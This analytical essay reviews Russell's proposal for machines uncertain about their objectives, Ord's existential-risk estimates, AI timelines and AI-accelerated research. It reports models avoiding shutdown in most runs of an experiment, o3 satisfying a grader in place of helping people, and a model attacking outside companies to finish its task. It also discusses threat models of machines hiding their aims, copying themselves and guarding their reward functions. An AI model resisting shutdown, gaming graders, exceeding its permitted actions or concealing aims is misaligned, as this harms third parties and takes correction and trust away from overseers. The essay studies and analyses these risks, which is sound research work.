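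Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a problem with machines that take people's actions too literally. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. Shape A requires the next block to go at the side. For shape B, the next block can go at the side or on top. The robot starts with a 25 percent belief in A, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people build as though they were alone, it expects this move every time from someone who wants A and half the time from someone who wants B. Its belief in A rises only to

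0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40 percent,

so it finishes shape B. Whenever the robot's starting belief in A is below one in three, nothing the person does on that turn can make it build A.

A robot does better if it expects the person to be teaching it. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning is easy to compute and lets the robot identify the goal in one step. They tested it only on simple block-building, and other researchers have worried that such a robot depends more on people behaving as it expects. Still, the example shows that a robot can be uncertain, follow all three principles and ignore correction because it has a poor theory of what people mean.

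### How much of this the laboratories use

Developers of language models now use much of Russell's third principle and very little of his second. They build reward models from human comparisons, a method that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces in part to Christiano and colleagues. Russell expected a change of this kind because people would pay well for an assistant that knew what they liked.

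But once developers have the reward model, they usually treat its score as a fixed objective. For example, in one stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, an existing reward model scores every answer, and training pushes the scores up, with a penalty for length. The human judgments went into the reward model earlier, and the language model gets no new ones during this stage. The stage therefore still follows the standard model, except that the objective is learned instead of written.

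Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this training also discourages the behavior Russell wanted. Judges usually rate one answer at a time, so a model gains more from a confident guess than from a question that would lead to a better answer later. Some variants of the training score harm separately or have a language model apply written principles. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) surveys these variants and finds none that explicitly trains models to match their confidence to their accuracy.

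*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses uncertainty about reward to choose which pairs of answers to compare, and estimates that this and continual retraining could cut the data needed for training by a factor of 1,000. This use of uncertainty doesn't give the finished model a reason to accept being switched off. The paper leaves uncertainty in the language model itself to future work.

Models can also defer without being uncertain, if developers reward them for it. *The Veto Variable* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could make deference stable. Tests of somewhat older models suggest that instructions, at least, have a large effect on whether models accept shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through math problems and learned partway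 that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. An instruction that put shutdown above everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

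These results are encouraging for models that have little at stake, and they suggest that some of the resistance came from confusion about the instructions. They provide little evidence about Russell's proposal, because nobody had trained the models to be uncertain about their objective. Russell wanted a machine that would understand why it should defer. A model that defers because it was told to may stop deferring when it gets a conflicting instruction.

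Laidlaw and colleagues have sketched how developers could try this with language models. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and a third model would grade whether the assistant had completed the task. This training would encourage the assistant to ask questions, but o3's behavior in the experiments of Højmark and colleagues suggests that the assistant might also learn to satisfy the grader instead of helping the person.

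## How soon, how suddenly, and whether self-improvement matters

Seven years after Russell proposed that machines should be unsure of their objective, developers have hardly tried the idea on a leading model. In a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) quoted by Overcoming Bias, he put superintelligent AI about eighty years away, which he considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's forecast. He thought nobody could really predict the date, but he was fairly confident of "some breathing space" because AI still needed several major breakthroughs. If it needed only one, he wrote, superintelligence could arrive suddenly and people would be unable to control it.

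Ord gave no date of his own in the AI chapter of *The Precipice*. He wrote that people who worried about AI and people who played down the danger agreed that human-level AI was decades away. They disagreed about whether a danger so far off should concern anyone yet. Christian's case doesn't depend on a date, because most of the systems in *The Alignment Problem* already existed.

### The survey behind Ord's dates

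Ord started from a survey of machine learning researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In 2016 Grace and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 percent after 9 years and 50 percent after 45, which gave Ord his dates of 2025 and 2061.

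Respondents disagreed a great deal about the date. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50 percent point 30 years away on average, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away. Senior and highly cited researchers gave much the same dates as everyone else.

The answers also changed with the wording. Grace and colleagues instead asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but this group put a 50 percent chance 122 years away. When they asked about particular jobs, the median date for automating the work of an AI researcher was 80 years away among Europeans, 109 among Asians and 124 among North Americans.

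Ord advised readers to treat the survey as a measure of what experts found plausible, not as a guide to when the machines would arrive. The answers were too inconsistent to support a stronger conclusion. Machines had not met the survey's definition by the end of 2025, but that was the most likely outcome under a 10 percent forecast. Opinion barely changed at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that put the 50 percent date at 2060, and gives 2058 as the equivalent date for 2016. Then language models improved, and in later rounds of the original survey the expected wait shrank by about 30 percent between 2022 and 2023 alone.

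### An asteroid due in 2069

Russell argued for starting early even if AI is far off, because the right time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. He asked whether anyone would say it was too soon to worry if astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069.

The 2019 survey's figures show how delaying research on controlling advanced AI could raise the risk of finishing too late. If the research takes 30 years, researchers who start in 2020 will finish in 2050, and the survey's respondents put the chance that advanced AI will already exist by then at 34 percent. If they start in 2035, they will finish in 2065, and the chance rises to 57 percent.

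Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that astronomers know what an asteroid is, while Russell was warning that some sort of "thing" would "interact" with people in some way. He compared this to warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. In such cases, he argued, it is usually best to save general resources and wait to learn more. On this view, the 30 years of work in the example can't begin until people know what they are working on, so the researchers who start in 2020 gain nothing. Hanson also thought Russell was asking for far more than early research by a few people, since Russell wanted AI and its neighboring fields to give up fixed objectives altogether.

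It was uncertain whether early research would help, but it has proved more useful than Hanson expected. Christiano and colleagues tested learning from human comparisons on a simulated robot in 2017, and developers later used the method to train chatbots. Other early concerns, such as how a machine could ever find out what people value, have held up less well.

The year 1500 is also too early for a fair comparison, because in 2019 researchers were already using neural networks and reinforcement learning, which today's systems use. Ord had a closer parallel in Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi's first discussion of an atomic bomb. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the bomb would work and take precautions.

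### What self-improvement explained

Without Bostrom's rapid self-improvement, Russell and Ord had to find other explanations for three steps in the argument:

| | Older argument | Russell | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people can't react in time | Ability rises too fast | People depend on the machines, which resist shutdown | The machine hides its aims until it is strong enough |
| Why one system prevails | The first to improve itself outruns the rest | None has to, because every machine with a fixed objective shares the flaw | It copies itself and recruits computers and people |
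| Why there is no second attempt | Nobody can dislodge the winner | The machine protects its objective | The machine protects its reward function and has backup copies |

Russell presents self-improvement as a worse case. He wrote that if an intelligence explosion came before people had learned to control machines only slightly more intelligent than themselves, they would have no time left and "the game would be over". His argument that the coffee robot would have reason to disable its off switch does not depend on an explosion.

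Ord mentions self-improvement twice in his chapter, as one of several ways a system might complete its takeover and as one of several reasons progress might come suddenly. Progress might also come suddenly if developers ran a system on thousands of times as much hardware, or if somebody made an unexpected breakthrough.

Both authors could cut these passages and keep their main arguments, but those arguments would then depend more on the claim that machines will resist correction or hide from it.

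Self-improvement doesn't have to produce an explosion. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research twice as fast, but that the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 1.5/2, or three-quarters, as long as the last one. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take 9, 6.75 and so on, and the whole endless series fits into

12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

Something, such as a shortage of chips, would stop the process before then, but the rise would be very steep. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, successive doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the machines are doing the research. Good explained why research would speed up, but he didn't show that it would speed up more quickly than the problems got harder. The researchers in the 2016 survey were doubtful, with a median estimate of a 10 percent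 chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them.

### If progress is gradual

Without an intelligence explosion, engineers might be able to handle AI as they have handled other machines, by waiting for a design to fail in small ways and then fixing it, and Hanson asked why they couldn't. He also doubted that future AI would consist of a few powerful agents, citing Eric Drexler's suggestion that it might be divided among many small services. One service might translate and another plan deliveries, and none would have a very wide scope. A wrong objective in such a service would do limited damage, because the service could not affect most of the things people can't live without.

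Developers have instead built general models that do many jobs. These models can still resemble Drexler's services in having narrow goals. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, for example, pursued nothing beyond its current task, but it attacked outside companies to complete it, so its narrow goal did not limit the scope of its actions.

Hanson's view of correction is better supported. None of the real incidents of 2026 involved a model that resisted its developers' attempts to retrain it, and some newer models behaved better in replays. If that continues, Russell's argument implies a series of accidents, some serious, but doesn't settle whether any will be beyond repair.

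People also have to correct faults quickly, because even steady progress can produce new models before anyone finds the faults in earlier ones. Anthropic did not discover one of its January incidents until August, about seven months later. If a company trains a new generation of models every six months, one more generation appears before anyone knows about such a fault. If progress doubles in speed but finding faults takes just as long, two more appear.

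In one of Ord's scenarios, a machine hides its aims. Slow progress makes it less likely to succeed, because weaker systems with similar aims would probably act on them first and get caught. Another of his scenarios, a gradual handover of wealth and power, doesn't depend on fast progress.

### The breakthroughs Russell was waiting for

Russell's eighty-year estimate assumed that researchers still had to make breakthroughs. Shah doubted that these were necessary. Russell still held his view in 2022, when he called the idea that AI needed only more data or computing power "overly optimistic". He wrote that machines had read thousands of times more text than any person, yet their understanding of language was still brittle. He also thought researchers needed new ideas to enable machines to make decisions over long periods and build on what they had learned. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy,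 who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins" and that success would take between five and 500 years.

Russell also predicted that within a decade researchers would probably turn away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large network learns a whole task from data. They would return to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, and use deep learning mainly to process sights and sounds. He argued that deep learning was fragile and that its failures might cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail. He also thought networks were poor at representing general knowledge, whereas engineers could inspect a system that reasoned from explicit knowledge and improve it by telling it things. Russell acknowledged that many researchers disagreed.

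The decade has more than five years to run, but so far the field has moved in the opposite direction. The leading models are still large networks, and they now work for hours on tasks that require planning. In 2026 one of them disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. The training methods behind this may or may not be breakthroughs of the kind Russell meant. But they took only a few years to develop, and the field didn't have to abandon deep learning to find them, so Shah's doubt now looks better founded than Russell's confidence.

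Russell's proposal that machines be uncertain about human preferences would have suited the kind of AI he expected much better than the kind that arrived. Engineers can write that uncertainty directly into a system that reasons with explicit probabilities, but they have to train it into a large network.

Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain in September 2023 with a new afterword. According to *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), the publisher advertised it as a guide to a future "coming sooner than we think", although that wording is hard to reconcile with a future eighty years away.

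Ord also made a forecast that has partly failed. In his 2024 talk, he suggested that language models were quickly approaching human ability because they learned from human writing, that they might level off there, and that any new method that took them further might work more slowly. They did not level off in mathematics and programming. In 2026 Ord attributed this to the fact that a computer can check answers in these subjects, so a model can attempt a problem repeatedly and learn from what works. A model can't learn to run a café this way, because someone would first have to let it run 100,000 cafés at a loss.

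### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It examined performance data for released and unreleased models, surveyed staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

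The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

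If the estimate is right, AI must be helping the researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose that computing power normally supplies 40 percent of progress and better methods supply 60 percent. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must supply 1.6 units of progress where they used to supply 0.6 for the total to reach 2. Methods must therefore improve

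1.6 / 0.6 ≈ 2.7

times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, where labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to become 2.7² ≈ 7 times as productive.

The same calculation for METR's other estimates gives very different answers:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in labor |
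|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 2.9 | 4.2 | 17 |

Cotra settles on roughly 10, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and then need more and more help to keep up the new pace. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported, though people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them. The results in the table depend heavily on the first column, ranging from AI as a useful assistant at the low end to each researcher doing more than two weeks' work in a day at the high end.

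Anthropic is cautious in its statements about present models and much less so about future ones. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed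 little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In 2016, researchers expected the automation of their own jobs to be around a century away. Ten years later, AI has not replaced Anthropic's researchers, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making self-improvement its core business plan, with a warning that rivals will win if it fails. Russell and Ord could have left self-improvement out of their books, but on this reading Anthropic now tells investors that it is trying to achieve it.

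### Who expects an explosion

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) largely agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, so readers have to take that finding partly on trust.

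Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. In his July 2026 interview he contrasted the old picture, of a program that rewrites its own code until nobody can stop it, with what companies are doing now, with thousands of people and AI systems working together. AI takes over the coding and the simple experiments first. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and come up with new concepts, and Ord didn't think AI had shown that it could do either. Even if it could, he said, progress might flatten out as the problems became harder. He thought the companies' approach to self-improvement was somewhat safer, because people stay involved and can correct mistakes.

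METR's findings, published four months later, count against part of this. The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modeling, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its findings are only weak evidence about whether AI can supply the rare ideas that Ord thinks research may depend on. The case for an explosion within a year holds only if those ideas are unnecessary or AI starts having them soon.

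Ord doesn't find this very comforting, because a temporary acceleration could restore much of what self-improvement did in Bostrom's argument. Say that one company is a year ahead of another. For a year, AI lets the leader make five years' worth of progress while its rival makes one. The lead grows to

1 + 5 − 1 = 5 years,

measured at the old pace, and the leader may be able to dominate without any explosion. People would also skip the weaker systems whose failures might have warned them. With cars and guns, Ord said, society met less powerful versions first and learned from the harm they did.

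His 2026 forecast reflects this uncertainty. He gave an 80 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive between 3 and 100 years from then, and an even chance that it would arrive by 2038. He defined transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if their goals were wrong and that were doubling the speed of scientific progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, used a different milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. His median was 2030, but his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Because the two ranges overlap, quoting only the medians makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

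Ord warned governments not to treat such wide ranges as permission to pick whichever date they like. They need emergency plans now in case the early dates are right, and should also start slower work that could prevent the harm. Research on Russell's proposal is closer to the second kind of preparation. People who began it today would have about twelve years to finish on Ord's median and four on Kokotajlo's.

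## How likely: the one-in-ten estimate and its critics

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten. He gave figures for other dangers too:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
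| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 percent, close to Ord's rounded total. Without AI it would be about 9 percent, so about half of the total comes from his one-in-ten estimate for AI.

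The estimates for natural risks and for AI rest on very different evidence. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1 percent chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower than 1 percent per century. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) suggested to Ord that his estimates were highest for the least familiar dangers. He agreed that there was a strong connection, because it takes a long record to show that a danger is rare. He added that new evidence could change the estimates for unfamiliar dangers the most.

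### What one in ten covers

Ord's one in ten is the chance that people permanently lose control of their future, with bad results. He dates the catastrophe to the moment it becomes too late to prevent, which could be long before anyone is harmed. People often repeat his figures as chances of extinction, as in the title of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) and the introduction to Ord's own podcast interview. But Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He thought a machine that went badly wrong might keep people alive because they would be the most interesting things within its reach.

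The figure also assumes that people will respond to the danger. If they went on mostly ignoring existential risks, Ord would put the total risk at one in three instead of one in six. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought near misses and warnings would probably prompt people to remove one. A reader who expects governments to ignore the warnings therefore has reason to choose higher estimates.

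Ord wrote that his numbers show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means 3 to 30 percent. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even this range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject. A commenter suggested that it came from rounding, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be wrong by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That may explain the factor of 3, but a guess can be wrong by much more than its rounding error. The error could also be lopsided, because the true risk could be a hundred times lower than 10 percent but not a hundred times higher.

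Aird also couldn't tell which dangers Ord had counted. A machine that seizes power for itself clearly belongs in the estimate, but Ord may not have included a machine that obeys a dictator, or a system with no aims of its own that makes nuclear war more likely. He mentions misuse and a slow handover of power in the same chapter, but his table has no separate entry for either. If he left these dangers out, his figure for all catastrophes involving AI should be higher than one in ten.

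### The two factors

Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of AI researchers, that there is about a one in two chance of AI that outperforms people at almost every task within the century. *The Precipice* leaves the other factor implied, but Ord stated it to Wiblin and colleagues. If such AI arrives, he thought, people have an 80 percent chance of coming through with their future still in their own hands. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. Other values give quite different results:

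| Chance that such AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |

Ord's one-in-ten estimate combines a 50 percent chance that advanced AI arrives with a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Raising the first figure to 100 percent would only double the estimate. Disagreement about the second can change it tenfold or more, so most of the argument should be about the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists.

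Ord defended the one-in-ten estimate partly by pointing out that the people trying to align AI found the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. This is some evidence, but people who already think a problem is hard and dangerous are more likely to choose to work on it.

A skeptic may start by treating the chance of losing control of AI as close to zero until someone proves otherwise. Ord thought this might help scientists avoid false discoveries but was a poor way to estimate a probability. He would start somewhere between 5 and 95 percent. Koehler objected that people would then have to worry about everything they knew nothing about. Ord accepted that something has to limit the worry, and said he would be much less concerned without the analogy with human intelligence and the argument that maximizing agents have reasons to deceive people and take control. His 20 percent estimate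 is therefore not independent evidence for those arguments, and anyone who finds them weak should lower it.

### What AI researchers said

Ord used the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers to show that concern about AI was not a fringe position. Grace and colleagues had asked how machines better than people at every task would affect humanity in the long run. The median estimates were 25 percent for a good outcome, 20 percent for an extremely good one, 10 percent for a bad one and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12 percent wanted less.

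The 5 percent looks like half of Ord's estimate, but the question took the arrival of the machines for granted, so the right comparison is with his 20 percent. Combined with an even chance of arrival, the survey's answer gives

0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 percent,

which is a quarter of Ord's figure and just outside the range he allowed for error. However, some respondents might not have counted every permanent loss of control as "extremely bad".

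Ord also wrote that 70 percent of the researchers agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous. That slightly overstates their agreement, because AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, asked whether the argument identified an important problem. AI Impacts reported that two-thirds of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. A researcher could call it moderately important and still doubt that it would ever cause a catastrophe. Each participant also received only a random selection of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

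A larger survey in 2023, which Grace and others reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), came closer to Ord's question. It asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Wording again affected the answers. With no time limit, the median was also 5 percent, but it was 10 percent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

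The gap between the median and the mean helps explain Ord's own estimate, which he told Wiblin and colleagues was the average of a broad range of possible values. If someone gives equal weight to risks of 0.1, 1, 10 and 30 percent, the average is just over 10 percent, even though they think there is an even chance that the risk is 1 percent or less.

### What forecasters said

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 percent. The groups spent months exchanging arguments, but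 their estimates hardly moved closer together.

These questions leave out a takeover that kills few people, so Ord's figure should be somewhat higher. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions resolved within a year or two, and they have since done badly at predicting AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates, but a weaker reason to distrust their view that people would keep powerful AI under control.

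Other forecasts came out closer to Ord's. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combined predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus with some personal guesses, and its figure for AI was similar to Ord's when rounded to half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three).

### Fodor's one in two thousand

Aird collected published estimates of the risk from AI up to May 2020, which ranged from 0.05 percent to 50 percent. They did not all measure the same thing. For example, Christiano estimated that failures to align AI reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and called this "kind of a random number". Aird also warned that many of the estimators had talked to one another or seen one another's figures, so agreement among the estimates is weak evidence. But even close colleagues could disagree. William MacAskill, who founded the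 effective altruism movement with Ord, put existential risk from all causes this century at 1 percent.

The lowest estimate of AI risk on Aird's list came from James Fodor, in a reply to *The Precipice*. Fodor complained that Ord never explained how he had reached his numbers, so nobody could check them. Fodor divided the route to catastrophe into four steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Rohin Shah answered with numbers of his own, first for a single dominant AI and then for many AI systems that take power together:

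| Step | Fodor | Shah, one system | Shah, many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people arrives this century | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It is able to take power | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 for both steps |
| It has a reason to take power | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| People's loss of power is permanent | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Overall risk** | **0.05%** | **1.2%** | **8%** |

Fodor and Shah disagree most about whether a machine's control over humanity would be permanent. Fodor thought that a machine in power might change its goals and so might not subjugate humanity forever. Shah replied that a machine misaligned enough to subjugate people was very unlikely to change in a way that set them free.

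Shah's two results also show how much an estimate depends on how the problem is divided. His first result was low because he doubted that any single system could overpower everyone else. But if many systems wanted power and could coordinate, he thought they would very probably succeed.

Each of Fodor's three factors of 0.1 looks moderate alone, but together they reduce the risk by a factor of a thousand. If each were 0.3, his estimate would be 27 times as high, at about 1.4 percent. He said that nobody should take the numbers very seriously and that he offered them to show where he disagreed with Ord.

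Some of Fodor's reasons look weaker now. He doubted that methods such as deep learning would work without a clear measure of success, but they have since done so in chatbots. Still, his result would change little even if such AI were certain to arrive, because his other three factors would leave the risk at 0.1 percent. Progress since 2020 has therefore not settled his dispute with Ord.

A more general criticism is that the largest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. If ten dangers each have a true risk of 1 percent, and each guess is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, at least one guess will almost certainly be 3 percent. Anyone who picks the largest guess will then have picked an overestimate. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether it makes the top estimates of existential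 risk 50,000 times too high, which would put the risk from AI at one in 500,000. The size of the effect depends on how much of the gap between AI and the other dangers comes from errors in the guesses, which is hard to measure. Still, the criticism is a fair reason not to treat AI's top ranking as a discovery.

### Whether a high risk makes prevention more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that many estimates of existential risk go well beyond the evidence. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he also showed that even if the high estimates are right, in a simple model a greater risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable, although people who care about the long-term future often assume it does.

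Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth one unit, and that the risk in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r* is one in six, the future is worth 5 units, and removing only this century's risk raises that to 6. If *r* is one in a thousand, the future is worth 999 units, and removing only this century's risk raises that to 1,000. The gain is one unit either way. When the risk is high, people who survive this century will probably not last much longer.

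Ord answers that the danger will not stay the same. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a period with this much risk could last only a handful of centuries, since people would either fail or learn to reduce the risk. If it fell to one in a thousand after this century, removing a one in six risk now would be worth about 167 units. He therefore needs a low estimate for later centuries as well as a high one for this century. The low estimate is harder to support because it depends on institutions that nobody has built. This doesn't matter much to readers mainly concerned about people alive today, because a one in ten chance of catastrophe would be reason enough for them to act.

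### Arguing with and without a number

Russell and Christian don't base their arguments on a probability. Russell argues that the stakes are enormous and that nobody knows how to control machines more capable than people, and Aird's list of AI estimates has no entry for him. He had defended Bostrom in a similar way in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the case in *Superintelligence* did not depend on a prediction that superhuman AI was near. Christian relies on failures that have already happened. Critics can't refute either author by revising an estimate, but a government that accepted everything both men wrote still wouldn't know whether to spend more on reducing AI risk than on preventing pandemics.

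Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and describe them only in words, because "serious" could mean one in ten or one in a million. He didn't expect his chapters to compel readers to accept his numbers, but thought they would want to know what he believed. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* shows a drawback of giving numbers, since Ord's total drew headlines and reached a politician's speech in Australia, where few listeners would have read his caveats. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards and concluded that no single method of producing them is best, though some suit particular purposes better.

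Ord wrote that a skeptic who put the risk at one in a hundred would not be far from his own estimate of one in ten, because it takes little evidence to move a person from one figure to the other. In odds, 10 percent is 1 to 9 and 1 percent is 1 to 99, so evidence 11 times more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one would move Ord from 10 percent to 1. But evidence of the same strength in the other direction would move him from 10 percent to 55. The calculation shows how easily these estimates could change, but it gives no reason to prefer Ord's to the skeptic's.

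Ord's practical point, that even a 1 percent risk would make AI a key global priority, is stronger. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argued from a 1 percent chance of extinction, which amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He added that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. This argument puts the burden of proof on the companies building AI, and it works for a wide range of risk estimates.

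In his 2024 talk, Ord declined to give new figures. He said that changes in AI since *The Precipice* had "no clear direction for the overall risk", with governments' new interest making things better and competition between companies making them worse. He also said that none of his numbers had moved far and that he usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. With that rounding, the risk from AI could have doubled without changing the entry in his table.

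His forecast of July 2026, with its 80 percent range of about 3 to 100 years for transformative AI, suggests that one of the two factors has risen. If he thought dates before and after that range equally likely, he was giving such AI roughly a 90 percent chance of arriving within a century. Transformative AI does not have to outperform people at almost everything, so this is not quite the event he had in mind in 2020. But if the chance of catastrophe after its arrival were still 20 percent, the overall risk would be

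0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent.

The estimate would stay at one in ten only if that chance fell to about 11 percent. Better regulation could lower the chance, and a race between companies could raise it.
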